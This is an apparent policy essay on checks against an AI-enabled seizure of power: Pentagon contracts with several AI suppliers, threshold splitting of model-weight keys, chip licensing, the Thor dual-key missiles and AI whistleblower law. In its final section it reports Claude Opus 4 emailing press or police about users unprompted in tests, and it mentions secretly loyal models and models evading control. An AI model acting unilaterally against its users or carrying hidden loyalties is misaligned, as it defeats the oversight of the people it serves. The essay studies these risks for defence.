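Google's contract is classified, and the terms reported in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* come from an anonymous source. Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the deal. In 2018, a staff revolt ended Google's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. This time the company's leaders held firm, according to Fortune (2026).

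OpenAI published part of its contract. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, that its engineers stay involved, and that it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. OpenAI could therefore notice and stop some kinds of misuse, which Google apparently cannot. On 2 March, OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

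But the wording leaves a president some discretion. It forbids the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or "Department policy" requires human control, and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, but the published sentence on human control includes no date. The contract also allows use of the model for domestic law enforcement where the Posse Comitatus Act permits it. That act generally keeps the army out of policing, but a president can invoke the Insurrection Act as an exception.

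The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI says it rejected the clause and that the final contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the signed contract included the clause, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. A military has ordinary reasons to want such a model, since one that refuses to answer questions about weapons is of little use to it. But a model that rarely refuses would also be less likely to refuse an illegal order.

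On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, gives this date and notes that SpaceX now includes xAI. The eight contracts do not amount to eight independent checks, because some of these companies mainly provide chips or cloud computing. By the end of August, the department's general AI portal offered Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

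The department's reasons for wanting several suppliers had little to do with preventing coups. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the department wants to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one seller. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake because the industry's leader changes so often. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude. In October the technology chief of Palantir, which runs the military's Maven targeting system, said Claude had been replaced with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

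Replacing Claude therefore took more than six months, although Maven had switched earlier. A delay like that could help people resist a seizure of power, but it happened only because the military had depended on one company. The next switch should be quicker because the alternatives are already installed. Having several suppliers protects the government from a company that wants to seize power, but it also makes it easier for a president to drop a company that refuses an illegal order.

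### When any supplier will do, and when all must agree

A military that buys AI from several suppliers could let any one of them carry out an order, or it could require all of them to agree before the order goes ahead. The Pentagon has adopted the first rule, which lets a president get around suppliers that refuse an order as long as one accepts it. The second rule would let any single supplier block the order.

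Suppose a president gives an improper order to three suppliers, and each has a 50% chance of refusing, regardless of what the others do. If the president needs only one supplier, the order fails only when all three refuse, which has a 12.5% chance (½ × ½ × ½). If the president needs all three, the order succeeds only when all three accept, which also has a 12.5% chance, so it fails 87.5% of the time.

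A single supplier would block the order half the time. Under the any-supplier rule, the president needs only one supplier to comply, so adding suppliers makes the president more likely to succeed. With eight suppliers deciding independently, the chance of blocking the order falls to 0.4%.

The Pentagon still had a frontier developer bidding in its contest to develop drone swarms, with $100 million in prizes, when Google and OpenAI were cautious, because xAI was bidding too. Google withdrew in February after an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that month that OpenAI was bidding only to translate voice commands into digital instructions, not to control the drones.

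The suppliers are unlikely to decide independently, because they all sell to the same customer, have seen what it did to Anthropic, and know that a rival may take any work they turn down. When Google signed, it said it was proud to join a "broad consortium" of suppliers, a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Being one of many suppliers probably makes it easier to accept the work. But the suppliers might all refuse a flagrantly illegal order together. OpenAI says that several other frontier developers generally share its limits.

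The following table shows how much these assumptions matter for three suppliers.

| How the suppliers decide | Blocked if any supplier will do | Blocked if all must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each refuses with probability 50%, independently | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Each refuses with probability 20%, independently | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| 50%, but half the time they all make the same choice | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| 50%, and they always make the same choice | 50% | 50% |

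If the suppliers tend to decide alike, requiring all of them to agree loses some of its advantage over requiring only one to agree. Pressure that makes every supplier less willing to refuse weakens both rules, but it leaves the second with almost no effect.

If a rule requiring every supplier to agree covered everything the military does, one company could halt a lawful operation, or threaten to do so to get a better price. Thayer's complaint about unelected executives deciding military questions would then apply to several companies at once. The rule would be easier to defend if it covered only a few rare decisions, such as using armed AI systems inside the United States or changing whom they obey.

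None of the published terms from 2026 contains such a rule. OpenAI can block misuse of its own model, but it cannot stop the Pentagon from giving the same task to Grok. A contract alone would not be enough, because a president could stop using any supplier that objected. The weapons would have to be unable to operate without every supplier's approval.

### Whether the rivals will stay close enough

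Companies can check one another only while their models are about equally good, as the best ones were in November 2026. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. On 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

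The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equaled about four months of progress. OpenAI closed the gap within days. But the Pentagon has excluded Anthropic, one of the two leaders, so it cannot use Claude to check OpenAI's models. The scores are also a poor guide to models that companies have not released. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies were already using new models internally for months before releasing them.

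Cotra warns that an intelligence explosion could make a short lead decisive. Davidson's rough estimate is a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three ordinary years. At 14 points a year, that would be 42 points on Epoch's scale, so a company four months behind could trail by that much instead of by five points. The conversion is crude because nobody knows how the index would behave at that level, but a rival that far behind probably could not audit the leader.

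Some forces favour having several AI developers. Davidson and colleagues count more than twenty groups that trained models near the frontier after 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. Hadshar and Davidson add that rising costs need not leave only one company, because two can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. Both points would be less reassuring in a fast intelligence explosion, because the leader could pull ahead before a competitor had time to raise money and build data centres.

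Governments could try to keep the companies' AI about equally capable, but Cotra thinks this would be hard to do and would leave less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leading company sell its rivals the weights of somewhat weaker models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

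Selling internal models to anyone would conflict with security controls like those of June 2026. All these measures also need outsiders to check that companies comply, and a government willing to act on what they find. A president working with the leading company would be unwilling to act on those findings.

Linch, a commenter on Cotra's post, thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies and that the executive branch would have a large say in how their models behave. The military could then still have several suppliers, but they would all train their models to follow the same instructions.

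## Splitting custody of model weights among several keyholders

An AI project can encrypt its model weights, which makes them unreadable without a key, and then divide the key among several companies or governments so that no single holder can run the model alone. This relies less on obedience than a rule that they must agree, which works only while people obey it. The mathematics for this dates from 1979 and is very reliable, but dividing the key protects the weights only while they stay encrypted.

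### How to divide a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with an older puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they need a separate lock for every possible group of five, with keys given to the six people outside that group. This requires 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

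Shamir's solution, a k-of-n threshold scheme, gives each of n people only one number, called a share. Any k of them can work out the secret from their shares, while k − 1 of them learn nothing about it.

In a 2-of-3 scheme, the secret is the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the secret is 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. It calculates modulo 13, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13, so 13 becomes 0 and 16 becomes 3. The three holders receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3.

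| Holder | x | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 3 |

Two points fix a line, so any two holders can find the secret:

- A and B see the line go from 10 to 0 in one step. That is a change of −10, which is 3 on the 13-hour clock. One step back from A's share is 10 − 3 = 7.
- B and C see it go from 0 to 3, so the slope is 3. Two steps back from B's share is 0 − 6 = −6, which is 7 on the clock.
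- A and C see it go from 10 to 3 in two steps. That is a change of −7, or 6 on the clock, so each step is 3, and one step back from A's share is again 7.

A alone knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the 13 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the computer chose the slope at random, so all 13 remain equally likely. A's share therefore contains no information about the secret, and even a superhuman codebreaker could only guess. The cipher that encrypts the weights has no such guarantee, although good ciphers have no known practical weakness.

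Real schemes use a far larger prime than 13, and they use a curve when more than two holders must agree. The secret is normally the key that decrypts the weights. Each share is about as large as the secret, so splitting the weights themselves would give every holder a file the size of the whole model.

The holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret, by picking a new random line that crosses the axis at the same height. Old shares do not combine with new ones, so a thief cannot gather enough by stealing them one at a time over several years. But enough old shares from the same set would still reveal the secret, so the holders have to destroy their old shares.

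### Six keys out of nine governments

MacAskill's Forethought proposal would, "if technically feasible", allow the model weights to be decrypted only if two thirds of the nine founding countries agreed. Under this 6-of-9 scheme, any four founders could block decryption, because the other five wouldn't have enough key shares. If three founders lost their shares, the other six could still decrypt the weights. A spy who stole five shares would learn nothing about the key.

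The United States can block any decision under the project's voting rules, but it would have no veto over this lock. Any six of the nine founders could open it, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude the United States. Six allies with a copy of the encrypted weights could therefore decrypt them over American objections.

Washington would probably not accept that. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss similar rules for controlling AI chips and expect major states to demand an individual veto, because the other members could otherwise combine against them. The project could meet this demand by encrypting the weights twice, with one key for the United States and another that any five of the eight allies could recover together. Any four allies could still block decryption by refusing to take part.

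Giving the United States extra shares would be a mistake. Shamir suggests extra shares for senior people, and in his example a company president with three shares can alone sign a cheque that otherwise takes three executives. If the founders received shares in proportion to their equity, the United States would hold 52 out of 67, enough to meet a two-thirds threshold by itself.

With one share per country, a president would need the help of five foreign governments to decrypt a new model, whereas the British veto over the atomic bomb in 1945 depended on Churchill alone. The president could still pressure the allies or tell them the model was for some harmless purpose, and their power to refuse is useful only if they understand what they are being asked to unlock.

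### Keys held only by Americans

A domestic version would not require the United States to accept a foreign veto. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a government-run project have a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject steps such as training a new model or expanding a system's permissions. Officials could ignore a board that had only legal authority, but they could not run an encrypted model without the board's consent if its members held enough of the key to block decryption.

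Instead of technical experts, the keyholders could be the company, the White House, the House leaders of both parties and a federal court, with one share each.

| Keyholder | What a president could do | What the company's head could do |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Threaten its contracts, restrict its exports or prosecute its executives | Choose who holds the share |
| White House | Choose who holds the share | Lobby, or offer help with the president's plans |
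| House leader of the president's party | Support a rival for the leadership | Lobby and fund campaigns |
| House leader of the other party | Order an investigation or an arrest | Lobby and fund campaigns |
| Federal court | Order an investigation or an arrest, but not dismiss the judge | Very little |

If three of the five shares are enough, a president and a company head who act together need only one more, and the leader of the president's own party is the obvious person to ask. If four are required, they must also win over the opposition leader or the judge. Requiring all five would let either the opposition leader or the judge stop the seizure alone, but one lost share or one obstructive politician would also halt ordinary work.

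A company head acting without the president would have a harder task, because opening a four-share lock would require help from three of the other holders. A president acting without the company could try to force it to cooperate. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act appears to let the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defence, although lawyers dispute how far a president could use it to take over AI development without Congress or the courts.

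A president cannot dismiss a judge or a House leader, but could have either arrested. The Constitution protects members of Congress from arrest during a session, but courts read its exceptions as covering all crimes. After an arrest, investigators might find the share in a safe. Otherwise, the arrest would help the president only if the rules passed the share to a more compliant successor. The holder could also destroy the share in seconds. In a four-share lock, destroying two shares would make that copy of the weights permanently unreadable.

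The congressional keys might also be unconstitutional. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions of the authority running Washington's airports. A law that let congressional leaders block the use of a government-run model could fail for the same reason. State governors might be better keyholders, since a president cannot dismiss them and they have their own police forces.

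Foreign keyholders are much harder to arrest or search because American police have no authority in London or Tokyo. American keyholders are likely to notice a plot earlier, and they would lose more if it succeeded. A lock could require both groups to agree, though this would give more people the power to stop legitimate work.

### What the lock does not protect

A computer has to decrypt a model's weights to run the model, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities*. Some techniques can compute on data while it stays encrypted, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Frontier models are thousands of times larger.

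Once the keyholders agree to run a model, the data centre has a working copy. They cannot withdraw their consent by hiding their shares again, because the computers already have the key. A president who took over the building could keep the model running by leaving the machines switched on. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own proposal for locking models. The proposal would require several parties to approve a model's release, but the laboratory that trained it could still misuse it internally.

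Other copies of the weights may also exist. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that many people end up with access to a large model's weights because so many teams help to build it. Encrypting the official copy does nothing about a backup that someone kept, and keyholders cannot prove that every backup is gone. Chips could encrypt the weights during training, so that no readable copy ever left the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests another partial remedy, developing models that run only on particular hardware. Neither remedy would help with an older model whose weights were never protected, and an older model might be good enough for a coup.

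A group that can use a model but cannot copy its weights may be able to train another model to imitate its answers. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem even for their most secure design.

A president who controlled the American data centres and kept the research staff could also train a replacement model, which the president could use without the allies' shares of the old key. Divided custody would then delay the seizure by the length of a training run, probably months today, though an intelligence explosion could shorten that considerably. To prevent retraining, the keyholders would need some control over the chips.

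### Secure hardware in 2025 and 2026

Some of these weaknesses come from letting ordinary computers handle the key. Chipmakers already sell processors with an isolated area that the rest of the machine cannot read. The keyholders could send their shares there, and the processor would assemble the key and run the model without revealing the weights to the data centre's operators. It could also send the keyholders cryptographic evidence of which software it was running, so they could withhold their shares if someone had changed it.

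Gekker and colleagues write that the gap between demonstrations of this technology and systems in everyday use is still substantial. Most work so far covers running models, not training them. They add that the hardware manufacturer now controls the keys by default. That company is usually American, so a president could pressure it.

One proposal is for engineers to build a "secure weight module", a dedicated, sealed device that stores the weights, performs only the calculations needed to run the model, and destroys its secrets if someone tries to open it. Its proponents think a finished module is probably several years away. Leading firms estimate that resistance to tampering by the strongest states will take between 18 months and four years to develop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protecting weights from the most capable states could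 take many years.

Those estimates are mainly about keeping out foreign spies and thieves. Protecting the weights from a president is harder, because American intelligence agencies are among the most capable attackers in the world and would have physical access to the machines.

### Chips that need outside permission

Hardware could also stop a group from training a replacement model. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip with thousands of small security blocks spread throughout its circuits. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition, and works only if it has recently received permission. To renew permission, the chip generates a new number and the authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip's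 calculations go wrong.

The chip does not need an internet connection because, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes, licences can arrive by any route, which could include a courier with a memory stick. The same design can require k of n authorised parties to sign new rules before a chip accepts them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says those parties could range from the chip's owner alone to "a quorum of states".

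Permission that expires gives every keyholder another chance to refuse, but it also lets each one coerce the others by threatening not to renew. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a few major powers must all sign any new rules, and each set of rules lasts perhaps three months. If they cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones, so one government cannot shut everything down. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a government that secretly defeats the lock on its own chips and then refuses to renew permission for everyone else. The United States would be among the countries best able to do this. It could also leave openly by making unrestricted chips, but no country has a complete supply chain for frontier chips, so the others would have some time to react.

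In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a simpler rule. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed off every week. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, which would make it hard to exempt an army. Buterin wanted to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous. His main concern was AI systems out of human control.

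Buterin's rule would be awkward to use against a coup. To stop one president, an international body would have to switch off industrial AI in every country, including AI that hospitals and power companies might depend on. It would be unlikely to do so on suspicion alone, and proof might come too late. A group that seized power just after the weekly signatures arrived would also have seven days before its chips stopped, which is a long time given how fast AI can work. Buterin calls the idea a stopgap, since a task that needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

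None of this is used to restrain a government. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described enforcement built into chips as largely theoretical. The paper discusses a version that would slow a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired, and compares this to an existing Intel product that charges customers to unlock features.

American legislation has the narrower aim of keeping advanced chips out of China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where the chips are, to stop smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that they could meet it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders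 cleared three chip export bills to join the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The main one would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Location checks could help allies if they also received the results, but as things stand these measures strengthen Washington's control over chips.

### The Thor missiles in Britain, 1958–1963

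Britain and the United States once shared physical control of nuclear missiles. In February 1958 they agreed to station 60 American Thor missiles in eastern England, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead. The first arrived that September, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history AF delivers first Thor IRBM*. Twigge and Scott (2000) explain in *The Other Other Missiles of October* that a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a launch.

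The British government had asked for wording that would "at least appear" to give it some physical control, partly because the Labour opposition was attacking it over American nuclear operations in Britain. It obtained real control, but the daily demands of running the missiles soon weakened American control. The original plan was to store the warheads separately and fit them in a crisis. That would have taken between 24 and 57 hours, and British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a Soviet attack. In May 1960 the two countries decided to keep the warheads on the missiles, which cut the time to 15 minutes. Someone complained to the American secretary of state that "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". AI keyholders would face similar pressure to leave a model decrypted, because a military that depends on the model cannot wait for six governments every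 time a computer restarts.

The lock also had faults. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to fix the problem on every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system.

Britain's veto was stronger than America's because the people around the missiles were mostly British. Twigge and Scott think British crews might have been able to arm the missiles without American consent, but they find it "virtually inconceivable" that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in each launch. If model weights were kept at a data centre in Virginia, the United States would have the stronger veto for the same reason.

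During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Britain's Bomber Command had 59 of the 60 missiles ready to fire within 15 minutes, apparently without consulting the Americans. He did not need their key because it controlled only the launch. Britain's key likewise gave it little influence over what Washington did elsewhere. The United States had about 5,000 other warheads that could reach the Soviet Union, and British military chiefs expected that Washington might inform them of an attack on Cuba instead of consulting them. A president with a second AI model could similarly ignore the keyholders of the first.

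The last Thors left service in August 1963. Neither government is known to have tried to fire one against the other's wishes, so the keys were apparently never tested against a deliberate attempt to defeat them.

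## Whistleblower protection for people inside AI projects

The British officers who held a Thor key worked beside the missile and could see what the Americans were doing with it. Someone who held part of the key to an AI model would probably work far from the data centre, and would rely on people inside the project to learn what the model was for. Courts and Congress have the same difficulty, since a judge needs a plaintiff with evidence and a committee needs to know which documents to demand. Each of these checks may therefore depend on a whistleblower.

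People inside AI companies have good reasons to stay quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but that the law had offered him little protection. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

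A single insider can still have a large effect. In September 2026, people close to talks on a bipartisan Senate AI safety bill said an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely prompted the bill, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

### What the law covers in late 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Congress has been considering a broader federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

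| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Not enacted |
| Who can report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53's transparency rules | Violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses, and failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, health or national security |
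| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or people inside the company with power to act |
| Main remedies | Injunctions and lawyers' fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and lawyers' fees |

SB 53 makes retaliation fairly hard to defend in court. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), an employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors and officers every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses.

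The people who receive these reports may be unable to do much with them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. It also criticises SB 53 for excluding contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour, and for limiting state fines for retaliation to $10,000.

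New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects people who report a public danger even if nobody has broken a law. The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects relatives as well as workers. But the AI Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, and a European court could do little for someone fired in San Francisco.

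Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action after the Senate sent it to committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill by mid-October. In early December the whistleblower protections were still not law.

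### Whether the law would protect someone who reported a coup

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the AI model must also help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

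Robot soldiers that obeyed an illegal order from the president would fit none of these descriptions, because a human would be directing them. A model secretly loyal to a company's head would fit better. Once the army was using it, an employee could argue that the model would evade its user's control. But the employee would also have to expect casualties or damage on that scale, and a well-planned coup might cause neither.

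The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". Legislators added that exemption while narrowing the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The exemption has an ordinary purpose, since California cannot supervise the army. However, an employee who thought a president's orders were illegal would risk a court later disagreeing. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, contains the same exemption.

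California's older whistleblower law fills part of the gap. It protects any employee who reasonably suspects a violation of state or federal law, and conspiring to overthrow the government by force is a federal crime. Selling the Pentagon a model with a concealed loyalty would probably be fraud. But earlier steps, such as keeping the best model for a few executives or training it to put the president's instructions first, may not be illegal.

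The federal bill would do better because it names dangers to national security and lets people go to any member of Congress. But it is weakened by protecting reports about a danger only if the company failed "to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that an employer could point to even a cosmetic response and say that the employee had no protection. They also want the bill to cover researchers at outside testing organisations and people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal. Refusal could matter as much as reporting during a coup. It mattered in 1973, when Nixon's attorney general resigned rather than fire the Watergate special prosecutor.

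They also suggest protecting employees' visas. That would help against a company that threatened to withdraw its sponsorship, but a president who wanted to silence a foreign engineer would control the immigration agencies.

The remedies would also come late. An employee would first complain to the secretary of labor, who serves the president, and could go to court if 180 days passed without a decision. Getting a job back would be worth little if the employer had taken over the government by then. The law would be most useful earlier, if the prospect of compensation persuaded someone to speak up while other institutions could still act.

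### Reporting from inside a classified project

None of this permits anyone to disclose secrets. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act", and an engineer who took classified documents to California's attorney general would probably be committing a crime.

Intelligence staff and contractors have a separate route under a 1998 law. They can take an "urgent concern" about an intelligence activity to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow the agency's security instructions. In both cases the agency head learns of the complaint before Congress does, even if the complaint is about a plot the head is leading.

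Another law forbids agencies to punish intelligence staff for using this route, but it leaves enforcement to the president. A law that Gitau and colleagues cite as a precedent has protected whistleblowers at government contractors since 2013, but it does not cover work for the intelligence agencies.

A military AI project might not count as an intelligence activity. Its staff could take concerns to the Pentagon's inspector general, but the secretary of defense can sometimes block that office's investigations.

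### The 2019 complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine

In a phone call on 25 July 2019, President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. The administration was then withholding about $391 million of security aid that Congress had approved for Ukraine. On 12 August an intelligence officer filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. The officer had not heard the call and relied on information that more than half a dozen officials had supplied over several months. Some of them said that White House staff had moved the record of the call to a system for much more sensitive secrets.

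Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent. He sent it on 26 August to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, who had until 2 September to give it to Congress. Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. The department's lawyers decided that a president's call with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so Maguire did not have to forward the complaint. This was an arguable reading of the statute, but it let officials who worked for the president hold back a complaint about him.

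On 9 September Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The administration released the aid two days later, though senators had also been pressing for it. Newspapers then began to report the substance of the complaint, and the House opened an impeachment inquiry on 24 September. The committees received the complaint the next day, 44 days after the officer filed it and 23 days after the legal deadline.

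The House impeached Trump in December. His defenders argued that Ukraine had received the aid without announcing any investigation, and the Senate acquitted him on 5 February 2020. Conviction needed 67 votes, and the two charges received 48 and 47. Two days later the White House removed Alexander Vindman, an army officer who had testified about the call, from his post there. In April Trump told Congress that he was dismissing Atkinson and put him on leave at once, which defeated the purpose of the 30 days' notice. He dismissed many more inspectors general in 2025.

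The law let the officer pass classified information to an independent-minded official who had to read it. Congress learned of conduct that the White House had tried to hide, and could question witnesses under oath. But the law did not get the complaint to Congress on time. Atkinson's decision to write to the committees did more to get it there than the deadline did, and a more compliant inspector general might have said nothing.

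Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, so the Justice Department could not use the same argument again. But the complaint still passes through the agency head, and the president can dismiss both the agency head and the inspector general. A president preparing a coup could replace them well before anyone had something to report.

### Allied staff as witnesses

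An American who took the same evidence to London would face much greater legal danger. American law makes it a crime to give defence secrets to a foreign government, even a friendly one. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who sold secrets to Israel, received a life sentence in 1987 and served 30 years. Pollard was a spy, not a whistleblower, but courts generally do not accept a good motive as a defence to such charges.

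Allied governments could instead send their own employees to work in the project, under an agreement that let them report home. Nobody appears to have proposed this as a protection against a coup. MacAskill's draft treaty gives the allies votes and kill switches but does not mention sending employees. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the closest American proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators could catch a company head hiding something from the government. They would be much less useful against a president, who oversees the Commerce Department they would work for.

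A British engineer on secondment would still have a job in London whatever Washington did. If Britain accredited the engineer as a diplomat and the United States accepted this, American police could not arrest the engineer either. The agreement would have to state the right to report clearly, because the Pentagon's usual rules forbid foreign exchange officers to act as a channel for information to their own governments. It could list what seconded engineers may always report, such as a change in whom the models obey or an order that shut the engineers out of part of the project.

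The Manhattan Project shows the value and the danger of this arrangement. British scientists worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, and the head of their mission kept Anderson informed. One of the scientists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The risk of spying would give American officials a serious reason to keep foreigners away from model weights, and a plotter could cite the same risk.

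The US government could also send the allied staff home, as abruptly as it cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's models in June 2026. A sudden expulsion would at least warn the allies, if the agreement made clear that expelling their staff breached their rights.

Domestic whistleblowers outnumber allied staff and understand American law and politics better. Their reports can also lead more directly to a subpoena or a court order. Allied staff are harder to punish, but their governments might decide that a good relationship with the president matters more than warning Congress. Churchill kept what he knew about the atomic bomb from most of his own cabinet. An agreement could reduce the risk that a government withholds a warning by having staff from several countries report separately, with copies to the leaders of both parties on the intelligence committees.

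### When few people are left to notice

All these protections work only if somebody sees the plot. Davidson and colleagues write that AI systems doing research could pass on a secret loyalty "without any humans knowing", and AI could also design weapons without engineers who might report it. The 2019 complaint depended on several officials who heard things in the course of their work and told a colleague, and AI assistants could do much of those officials' work.

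This is a strong objection to relying on whistleblowers after an intelligence explosion, but a weaker one before then, because a company has to automate its research while it still employs people who can see what it is doing. The law could also keep some people in place. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let regulators require companies to maintain set levels of "meaningful human oversight". But most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and a company could meet such a requirement by giving the oversight jobs to a few loyal friends of the chief executive.

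AI systems themselves could also alert someone outside the project. In 2025 Anthropic reported that in tests, Claude Opus 4 would often email the press or law enforcement about serious wrongdoing by its users when it had the right tools and instructions to take initiative. Anthropic does not want Claude to do this on its own authority yet. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 says that the model's judgement is not good enough and that society has no system for handling such reports. It does ask Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately.

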